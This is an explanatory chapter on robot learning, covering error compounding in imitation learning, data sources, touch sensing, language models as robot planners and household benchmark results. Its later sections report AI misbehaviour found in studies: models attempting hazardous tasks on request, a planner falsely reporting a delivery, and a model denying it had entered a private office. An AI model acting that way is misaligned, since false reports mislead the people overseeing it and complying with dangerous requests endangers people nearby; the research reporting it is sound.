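Small errors can compound in behaviour cloning, a problem that game-playing systems mostly avoid because they practise with their own mistakes. Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre to the left of where an operator would have stopped. The wrist camera now shows the glass from an angle that is rare in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse. That prediction moves the gripper further off, to a view that the recordings do not contain, so the policy's own actions have caused a distribution shift.

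Suppose a task has T steps and the policy loses one point for each wrong action. Let ε be the policy's average chance per step of choosing a wrong action in situations the demonstrator would have been in.

1. Until its first mistake, the robot is in situations that the demonstrations cover. Over T steps, the chance that it ever makes that first mistake is at most T × ε.
2. After the mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, where nothing is known about its error rate. At worst it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T.
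3. The expected cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

This bound is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J(π) is the total cost of a policy π and π* is the demonstrator's policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the bound to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell and note that the cost does grow this fast for some problems.

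If a task has T = 1,000 steps and the robot takes one wrong action in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), T²ε limits the expected number of mistakes to 100. This limit applies to the average over many runs. In roughly nine runs out of ten the robot makes no mistakes, and in the tenth a single slip may spoil up to 1,000 steps. At 50 commands a second, 1,000 steps last only 20 seconds. A five-minute chore has 15,000 steps, and the formula gives 22,500 mistakes, which is more than the number of steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

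Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts by training a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then controls the system itself, and an expert marks the right action for each situation it got into, including the bad ones. The program adds these corrections to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. DoorMan's student policy learned to open doors in much the same way as DAgger trains a policy.

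With such corrections, the bound falls to roughly uTε, where u is the largest number of mistakes that one wrong action can add, including itself, if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover immediately, u is about 1, and the bound in the example falls from 100 expected mistakes to Tε = 0.1.

The comparison is somewhat idealised. In the second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy gets into, which may be harder than those in clean demonstrations. Also, u is small only if mistakes can be undone. A gripper that is a centimetre off can move back, but if it drops the cracked glass, no expert can restore it. In that case u may be as large as T, which would make the second bound no better than the first.

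Both formulas describe a worst case, and real robots do considerably better. π0.7 completes chores that take thousands of steps, which would be impossible if every small deviation led to failure. Predicting actions in chunks helps, because 1,000 steps then require only 40 to 67 predictions. The training data also includes failures and runs in which a person stepped in to correct the robot. These show the model some of the situations its own errors lead to and how to respond.

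### Teleoperation, gloves and video

All the methods described so far depend on people to supply examples. These can come from a person controlling a robot remotely, a person wearing sensors, or a person using only a camera. Cheaper methods tend to leave out more information.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own images, joint positions and commands | Most of what a person would feel, and most places outside the laboratory |
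| Sensor glove | A person's hand movements, with sensors arranged as on the robot's hand | The robot's arms, body and camera view |
| Video with body trackers | How a person walks and moves their hands, almost anywhere | Forces, and the way a robot's hand would have to grip |
| Video alone | What people do and what happens as a result | Forces, exact joint positions and robot commands |

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data, but it is slow. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out for the Robot Olympics. Humanoids have the additional problem of overheating. When researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system for steering a humanoid with the operator's whole body, the robot's motors tended to get too hot after five to ten minutes.

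Sunday, which is developing a household robot called Memo, considers teleoperation a dead end. It argues that a company needs capable robots before it can deploy many of them, but needs data from many deployed robots to make them capable. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a glove with the same geometry and sensor layout as Memo's hand. People wear it while doing chores at home, and software removes the human arm from the images and adjusts for differences in height and reach. Sunday says this conversion works for 90% of the glove data. It trained its model without teleoperation and demonstrated the robot carrying wine glasses, plates and cutlery from a table to a dishwasher. It published no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the method can work.

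*EgoHumanoid* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements for a humanoid. The team recorded people doing chores in homes, shops and outdoors while wearing a virtual-reality headset, five motion trackers and a head-mounted camera. They also teleoperated a Unitree G1 through the same chores in a laboratory, and trained an adapted version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on both sets of data.

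The G1 is only 1.3 metres tall and has three fingers on each hand, so the group had to adapt the human recordings. One program estimated the depth in each image, redrew the scene from the robot's lower viewpoint and used an image generator to fill the gaps. A second program converted the person's walking into simple commands such as "forward" or "turn left", wrist movements into small changes in position, and finger curl into "open" or "closed".

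The robot then had four tasks that all required walking: placing a pillow on a bed, putting rubbish in a bin, moving a toy to another table, and loading a toy into a cart. In places where the group had human recordings but no robot recordings, the average score rose from 30.9 with robot data alone to 82.2 with both human and robot data. The paper's "51%" is this difference in percentage points.

These scores give partial credit for each stage, but the stage-by-stage results on OpenDriveLab's *EgoHumanoid* web page allow an estimate of whole-task success. If an attempt had to pass the earlier stages to reach the last one, which seems likely because the numbers fall steadily from stage to stage, the share of attempts that completed the whole task rose from 12.5% to about 69%, averaged over the four tasks. A model trained only on the human recordings did well with the pillow and the rubbish,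 but almost never got past the first stage with the cart.

The model had been trained on recordings of people in these places, even though the robot had never operated there. The conference version of the paper, *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (2026), adds a harder test in a place that appeared in neither the human nor the robot recordings. There the score rose from 57.5% with 100 robot demonstrations to 82.5% when the group added 300 human demonstrations from three different places. This 25-point gain better indicates how much human data would help in an unfamiliar home. With the number of recordings fixed, each additional place improved the result.

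Human recordings took 39.7 seconds each on average, compared with 62.1 seconds for teleoperation. The time saved is modest, so the main advantage is that people can record in places where nobody would take a humanoid. The method still has trouble with tasks that depend on the hand's exact orientation, because a human hand does not correspond closely to the robot's three-fingered one. Shi and colleagues call the overall success rate unsatisfactory.

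The trackers may not be necessary for walking. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company trained its Helix model to navigate cluttered homes on spoken commands using only first-person video of people. Figure gives no success rate, but its claim fits the EgoHumanoid results, in which walking transferred from people to the robot more easily than precise handling did.

Figure has since greatly expanded its collection of human video with an app, described in *Introducing Index*, that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Within four months, the app had over 44,000 weekly users and more than 16 million uploaded videos. Figure says that every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Programs reject poor or near-duplicate footage, analysts check for cheating, and software then captions the rest.

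### The 100,000-year data gap

Researchers disagree about whether this data is enough. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compared the data available to robots with the data used to train large language and vision models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for one of those models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time that combined video with motor commands amounted to about one year. Goldberg wrote that, at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as a chatbot.

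Goldberg doubts that other sources can simply fill the gap. Simulators model contact too inaccurately. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet reconstruct precise finger movements from flat images. He does expect data-driven methods to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he questions how soon.

The 100,000-year figure is the amount of data used to train chatbots, and nobody has shown that robots need as much. A model like π0.7 starts from a backbone already trained on much of the web's data, so the robot recordings mainly have to add movement. EgoHumanoid used about five hours of recordings per task, if its average recording times are typical. That was enough for a 1.3-metre robot to put rubbish in a bin in a new place, but nowhere near enough for the full range of household chores.

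Figure reports that people upload 30 minutes of video to Index every second, which comes to 43,200 hours, or 4.9 years, of video a day. At this pace, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundred times that rate, which would cut the time to less than seven months. If only the number of hours mattered, the gap could close before the end of the decade.

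An hour of human video is less useful than an hour of robot data, however. Robot data contains the commands sent to each motor and the resulting joint positions, so a policy can copy them directly. With video, software has to estimate the hand's movements, often while the hand hides the fingers, and then translate them to a different body. The 43,200 hours uploaded each day also include unsuitable clips and duplicates, which Figure later removes.

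Human videos also show few of the errors a robot makes, which matters because those errors can compound. People in these videos are good at their chores and rarely knock a glass or stop three centimetres short of a handle, as a robot might, so the recordings contain few of the situations that such errors lead to. Even 100,000 years of video of people clearing tables could lack an example of how to recover from a robot's own kind of error.

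An hour of human recordings from somewhere new would probably have helped the EgoHumanoid robot in an unfamiliar place more than another hour of teleoperation in the same laboratory. Human video seems most valuable for showing what places look like and what people do there, and robot data for teaching the last few centimetres of a movement. Figure says its internal results already confirm the value of more data, but it published no measurements with the announcement. Trials in unfamiliar homes could provide that evidence.

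### Touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and two-armed factory robots, thinks more video will not help with the last few centimetres. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that dexterity depends on touch, which a camera does not record.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Other sensors measure how far the muscles have stretched and how hard they are pulling. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

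Brooks also disputes the claim that enough data will solve object handling as it solved speech, vision and language. In those cases, he argues, learning began from signals that engineers had already put into a suitable form. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, and cameras and writing already preserved what matters in a scene or a sentence. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so a company that trains on video alone may be collecting a lot of the wrong data.

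Later results have weakened the broad version of this claim, and even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match. Brooks's essay cites the fifteen Robot Olympics chores as examples of what robots could not do. Physical Intelligence's robots have since done ten of them without a sense of touch, though they succeeded only about half the time. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of the tasks. π0.7 then learned to fold shirts and peel vegetables, also without touch sensors in the fingers. Wrist cameras evidently make up for some of the missing touch, for example by showing how a cloth bunches up in the gripper.

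The narrower claim is better supported. An error of a centimetre matters little with cloth, which does not break. But the right force for gripping the dinner glass depends on friction, and a camera can detect a slip only after the glass has moved. If a policy then takes half a second to respond, a falling glass drops 1.2 metres, which is more than the height of a table. A fast controller connected to a fingertip sensor could tighten the grip much sooner.

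Several developers are adding touch sensing, as Figure did in Helix 02. Sunday says force sensitivity lets Memo hold two wine glasses in one hand. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The wearer moves the robot hand by moving their own, feels resistance at the joints, and records the readings from its touch sensors. Existing video has no such readings, so developers have to collect touch data almost from scratch, and each recording depends on the design of the particular hand used.

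Goldberg proposes collecting training data from robots in commercial use. He would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules for jobs such as planning a path or controlling force, each of which engineers can test and repair without retraining everything else. A robot built this way might be reliable enough to sell, and so to start collecting data, before a purely learned one is. He cites Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and people help out, but over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data.

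This approach needs a first job that is narrow enough for the robot to be useful from the start. Parcels vary, but the task and the surroundings hardly change, so 22 years of sorting parcels teaches a robot little about handling dishes. Understanding AI describes a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot that picks boxes from the shelves of a pharmacy warehouse. Galbot has to retrain it for every new product, which the company says takes five minutes. This is workable in a warehouse, where someone decides which products come in, but in a kitchen a guest may bring a dish that the robot hasn't been trained to hold.

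## Language and vision models as the robot's planner

Language and vision models learn a great deal about kitchens from text and pictures on the web, and developers can use that knowledge by putting such a model in charge of a robot. The model interprets the scene and picks the next step, while a separate policy usually moves the joints. If a guest brings a dish that the robot has never held, the model can probably still identify it and work out whether it belongs in the dishwasher. In 2026 researchers got direct evidence of how general-purpose AI behaves in a robot by testing the strongest models available, including GPT-6 Astra, which had done very well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

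### Two speeds in one robot

A humanoid has to correct its grip many times a second, but a large model may need several seconds to interpret one picture. The first version of Figure's Helix system, from 2025, therefore ran two networks side by side. According to Figure's *Helix*, the slow one was a language and vision model with 7 billion parameters, and the fast one was a policy with 80 million.

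Seven to nine times a second, the slow network takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the user's request. It condenses them into a single list of numbers and stores the list in memory shared by both networks. The fast network combines the latest list with the newest images and sends targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It never waits for the slow network, so it sends 22 to 29 sets of targets for each new list.

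The list is therefore always slightly out of date. Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperation data and built the same lag into the training, so that the fast network learned to work with old instructions.

Figure said its robots could pick up thousands of household items they had never handled in training, but it gave no success rate. When somebody asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus. It had presumably learned how to grip from the recordings and to associate cacti with deserts from the web data.

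Helix's slow model passes its fast model a list of numbers that people can't read as a plan. Other developers have the slow model choose steps from a menu of skills written in words, so an engineer can check the plan or replace one half of the system without retraining the other. The drawback is that an instruction such as "pick up the glass" leaves out how hard to hold it.

### SayCan's rule

Google researchers released an early planner of this kind, SayCan, in April 2022. As Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts, a language model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, and that a placemat would make a poor one. But it had no information about what the robot was able to do at that moment. SayCan therefore gave every skill on the menu two numbers and multiplied them:

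score = P(the step is useful, given the request) × P(the robot succeeds, given the current state)

The first number was the probability the language model assigned to that step as the next line of the plan. The second was a trained network's estimate, based on the robot's current view, of the skill's chance of success. The robot carried out the step with the highest score, and then the program scored the whole menu again.

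Suppose the child at the dinner table is reaching for the knife. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Useful | Likely to succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the knife out of reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Carry a plate to the sink | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Call an adult | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Moving the knife is by far the most useful step, but the robot is bad at handling knives, so it reasonably calls an adult. If the developers had not included that option, the robot would have carried a plate to the sink while the child took the knife. Weighing a step's usefulness against the robot's chance of success works well for ordinary chores, where the robot can do the easy things first. In an emergency, the robot may choose an easy step that does not help.

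### What broad knowledge adds at the table

Even without robot data, a current model given a picture of this table would probably start with the knife, send the cracked glass to the bin instead of the dishwasher, and send the leftovers to the fridge.

The planner cannot measure how firmly to grip the cracked glass, though, and it is too slow to correct a slip. The fast policy or a controller beneath it handles both.

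Models recognise danger less reliably when they control a robot than when they answer written questions. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe written answers, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in homes. They attribute the difference to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. A model that misreads the scene can fail to apply a safety rule it knows.

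A planner may also recognise a hazard and go ahead because a user asked it to. Robocurve, an organisation that tests AI models on robots, asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to do dangerous things with a pair of real arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that the two models attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, excluding those in which the robot had to stab a doll. Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials.

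### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind's newest robot models, released in July 2026, handle planning and movement separately. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model, Gemini Robotics 2, that controls a complete humanoid, including its legs and fingers. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. With five-fingered hands, it could also tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to be faster and more precise, and the announcement gives no success rates for these tasks.

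The planner is a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for embodied reasoning. It builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Developers list the tools it may call, such as an action model, a navigation program or Google Search. The model monitors live video while the robot works and determines when to move on to the next step.

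Judging from video how much of a task is complete is difficult. In a test reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model had to choose among five ranges, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose correctly 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models tested, and many of its mistakes may have been off by only one range. It did better at finding the moment when something happened, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size would leave about 48 millilitres too much or too little in the cup.

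Hansen and Xu also found that the model stopped a humanoid when a person came close and restarted it once the area was clear. This would be a good first response to the child at the table, but a robot that stops whenever somebody is nearby can't clear a table while the family is sitting at it.

### GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm

OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra for robots. The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Astra could still teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's viewpoint. Understanding Robots traces the painting to a post by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. He gave Astra a cheap arm, some paintbrushes and a picture to copy, and the results were impressive after five iterations.

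Painting suits a slow model because the canvas stays still and a failed attempt wastes only paper and paint. Astra surprised roboticists by specifying the gripper's exact positions itself, without an action model to translate its instructions. In Robocurve's tests, Astra put a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. On a harder task, it succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

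Astra was briefly first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra ranked first because of the tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. A few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

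Researchers at Nvidia tested Astra on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, without training it on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives its success rate as 74.8% when it worked within a continuous coding session and 66.3% when it output the robot's actions directly. The two specialised models that Nvidia ran in the same evaluation scored 36.8% and 28.0%. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, but Nvidia did not run it in that evaluation.

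The coding-session version cost about $36.40 per completed task. The direct version cost $1.96, but it took an average of 18.56 seconds per prediction, while the specialised models took milliseconds. At that speed, the robot would start moving too late to keep the child from getting the knife.

### A language model in a humanoid body

In HomeBody, a team from Stanford and Caltech connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen the robot had never seen. The robot first explores the room while Astra decides where to look. Software turns the camera images and laser scans into a simulated copy of the kitchen, which serves as a memory of things out of view. Astra then calls on five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies what to do and where. A laptop calculates the arm movements.

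According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the robot collected bags of coffee and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another task it found a person's tablets in a drawer, although nobody had told it where they were. When its hand missed an object, it tried a different grip or moved to another position. If that failed, it reported the problem to Astra, which changed the plan.

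The robot worked in a new place without training data from it, which is close to what a household would want from a humanoid. But the team has shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still while Astra computes the next step, parts of the video run at 14 times normal speed, and its finger motors overheat with longer use.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has larger numbers, though from simulation. In November the company gave nine language models control of a simulated G1. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, each in a scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

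In every attempt, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Most also played a melody on a toy piano in most attempts. But in 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 with partial credit. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored 46.1.

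Grasping was the main obstacle. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though their instructions said it was fragile.

### Getting lost, falling behind and reporting success too soon

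Robots can also fail at planning when no grasping is involved. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tests six models on a robot with wheels and no arms, so only the planning can go wrong. The models had to find a delivery near the entrance of a building, work out which bag contained butter, and take it to somebody. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks. Three people who steered the robot through a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the building, averaged 95%.

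In one task, the person had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. People always did so, but the models failed to in all 30 of their combined attempts. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, although small differences between models mean little because each model had only five attempts at each task.

The models in that study are now more than a year old, and models have since improved a lot at some spatial skills. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human baseline, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

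Keeping track of a moving robot's position is a different problem. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked several models to walk a real four-legged robot once round an office corridor, and all failed. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small rubbish bin was out of the robot's way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin a couple of metres. Another model saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until somebody stopped it.

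A compass reading improved navigation for every model. For a simulated arm, Berman and colleagues added a marker that the model could move to any point in the image to see which object was there and how far away it was. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Some of these spatial failures therefore come from missing measurements, which a robot's sensors can supply.

Delay is harder to fix. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model directly controlling a legged robot's joints would need to issue about 83 commands a second, but current models issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even when the researchers paused the simulator while the models worked, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Two-speed systems avoid this problem by leaving balance to a fast policy, but the planner still has to detect when the situation changes. Companies therefore tend to use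 small planners, which lack some of the knowledge and reasoning ability of the largest models.

Better software can shorten the time a task takes. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, first with its original controls and then with tools that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed of movement. Laurente-Ticong reports that the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 and the average cost of an attempt from $164.34 to $12.72. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts with the new tools, compared with five of ten before.

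Planners also choose actions that the robot's body cannot carry out. In the Butter-Bench tests, a model tried to take the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. It began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that it had wheels. Another time, a model that was trying to warn people about some stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex robot, which is McCarthy's qualification problem applied to its own body.

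A false report of success can be worse than a visible failure, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. In Butter-Bench, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. More troubling, in simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A household that relied on such a robot's reports would sometimes be wrong about what the robot had done, such as where it had left a knife.

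### Is intelligence or physical skill the bottleneck?

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told The Economist that existing AI will be able to chain dexterous actions into complex tasks once robots can perform those actions reliably. He predicts that a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. OpenAI has merged its robotics team into its general research and applied divisions, saying that general models such as Astra had turned out to be directly usable in robots. The reorganisation also reflected pressure to cut costs.

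Benjie Holson, who proposed the Robot Olympics, used to doubt that language models were much use to robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains that they were good at planning tasks like listing the steps for making tea, but "ordering the steps is the easy part". Gajewski does not really contradict this, having assumed reliable dexterity from the start. The disagreement is mostly about how soon that dexterity will arrive, and whether it will come from larger general models or from data that robots collect.

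To complete a chore, a robot needs both a good plan and the ability to carry it out. As a rough example, suppose a chore has ten steps, the planner chooses the right plan 95% of the time, and the robot completes each step 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the robot finishes the chore about 33% of the time (0.95 × 0.9¹⁰). A perfect planner would raise this only to 35%. With the original planner, raising the success rate of each step to 99% would bring it to 86%.

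But a planner can also make up for clumsy hands. If it detects every failed step and retries it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9), and the robot again completes 86% of its tasks with the same hands. If it detects only half the failures, the robot completes 54%. Detecting failures therefore helps far more here than making better plans, and current planners do it poorly.

Berman and colleagues let language models supervise MolmoAct, a specialised action model for robot arms. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, every language model made MolmoAct's results worse, mostly by interfering when it should have accepted its movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. The language models were most useful on tasks beyond MolmoAct's training,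 which is also where a household robot would need them most.

The argument that physical skill is the main obstacle rests on results like the five dishes in 90 attempts. But those models had to program the fingers themselves, and might have done much better with a trained grasping policy. Recent progress also suggests that general models can learn precision. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot policies on its index. The leading system's odds of success on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August, but rose 21-fold in the next three months. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

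Some roboticists expect the two-speed design to last even if general models keep improving. According to unwire.hk, Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University thinks robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a constant internet connection. Russ Tedrake, a professor at MIT who also runs a robotics company, pointed out that robot companies have factory experience that AI laboratories may lack. That matters because, as The Economist observed, it is much easier to do a task once than hundreds of times a day for years.

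Retries can make up for a lot of clumsiness when a failed step only wastes time, as when a robot drops a toy on the carpet. The robot may get only one attempt with the cracked glass, so its hand has to succeed the first time.

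## Tests in homes the robots had never seen

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested two-armed robots on wheels in three homes that were not in their training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, clothes in the laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Until then, developers had mostly tested robot models in rooms that closely matched the training data. A high score in such a room is weak evidence that a robot would manage in a stranger's kitchen.

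### About a hundred training homes

The model was π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0.5* that they had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, including fixed arms the company had set up in many homes, and from web data such as captioned pictures.

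To measure how much each additional home helps, the group trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. The robots did four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in any version's training data. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test rooms.

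According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), about 100 training environments are enough to approach the control's performance. That is far fewer than the 10,000 levels agents needed in the Procgen games, but π0.5 started with much more knowledge. A model that Black and colleagues trained on the 104 locations without the other data sources did much worse. So did a model trained in the test rooms without those sources, which suggests that broad experience helped more than knowing the room.

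Another test used kinds of objects that did not appear in the robot data. The robot had to pick out the object a person named and put it away. The full model succeeded 94% of the time. A version trained without the web data succeeded 74% of the time, presumably because it recognised fewer of the objects. Removing the recordings of fixed arms in many homes lowered the success rate the most, to 31%.

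A model that does as well in new rooms as in familiar ones can still fail in both. π0.5 had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times. When Black and colleagues had an expert choose each step, the robot did slightly worse than when the model chose, so better planning would probably not have helped much in these rooms.

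The scoring gave partial credit. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%, so one that always left one of four plates on the counter would score 75% without ever finishing the chore. Each result in the real homes is an average of only ten trials. The scores support the claim that π0.5 could work in an unfamiliar home, but readers can't work out from them how often it finished a whole task.

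### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a larger and stricter test with a humanoid, which has to walk, bend and keep its balance while it works. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a new model, Helix 2.5 (Adcock, 2026). The earlier Helix 02 had learned from recordings made where the robot would later work, but for Helix 2.5, Figure says it collected no data in the 30 homes.

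The model started from random weights and trained first on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people at work. Engineers then used recordings from other places to turn it into three policies, one each for tidying toys, folding towels and making a bed. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) points out that no single set of weights did all three chores.

The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots. Figure set them aside before the experiments, and an AI model, then a person, checked that none of them appeared in the recordings of the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were the ones already in each home. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels or messed up the bed, without putting anything in a fixed position.

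Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the grading rules in advance and graded the trials blind. The company gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. The table gives the number of successes in 140 trials of each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | No pretraining | Pretraining on Index |
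|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket, at most 3 minutes each | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket, at most 1 minute each | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third, duvet smooth, at most 1 minute per pillow and per side | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All 420 trials | | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

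Figure's text gives 9% for the policies without pretraining, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but those policies are a weak baseline because they started from random weights and learned only from the recordings of the chores. Most developers start from a language and vision model, as Figure did for Helix 02, and the experiment does not show how much Index improves on that approach.

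In a separate comparison, Helix 2.5 used half as much chore data as a Helix 02 policy and matched its success rate on the same chore, even though Figure had trained the older policy at the test site.

Figure also says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index. That could still be a lot of practice. If the model had trained on 100,000 hours of video (an invented figure), 1.9% would be 1,900 hours of people folding towels. The robot then trained again on each chore directly. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that "zero-shot" here refers to the homes and the objects, and that the robot had learned the chores beforehand.

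More video may help further. Figure trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and the models' error in predicting robot actions fell steadily. The decline was regular enough for the company to forecast the error for the largest portion almost exactly from the errors for the smaller ones. But a lower prediction error does not guarantee more success at tasks such as folding towels, and Figure did not forecast the success rate in homes.

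### The margin of error

With 237 successes in n = 420 trials, the observed rate is p = 0.564. If every trial were independent, the standard error would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.024

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 52% to 61%.

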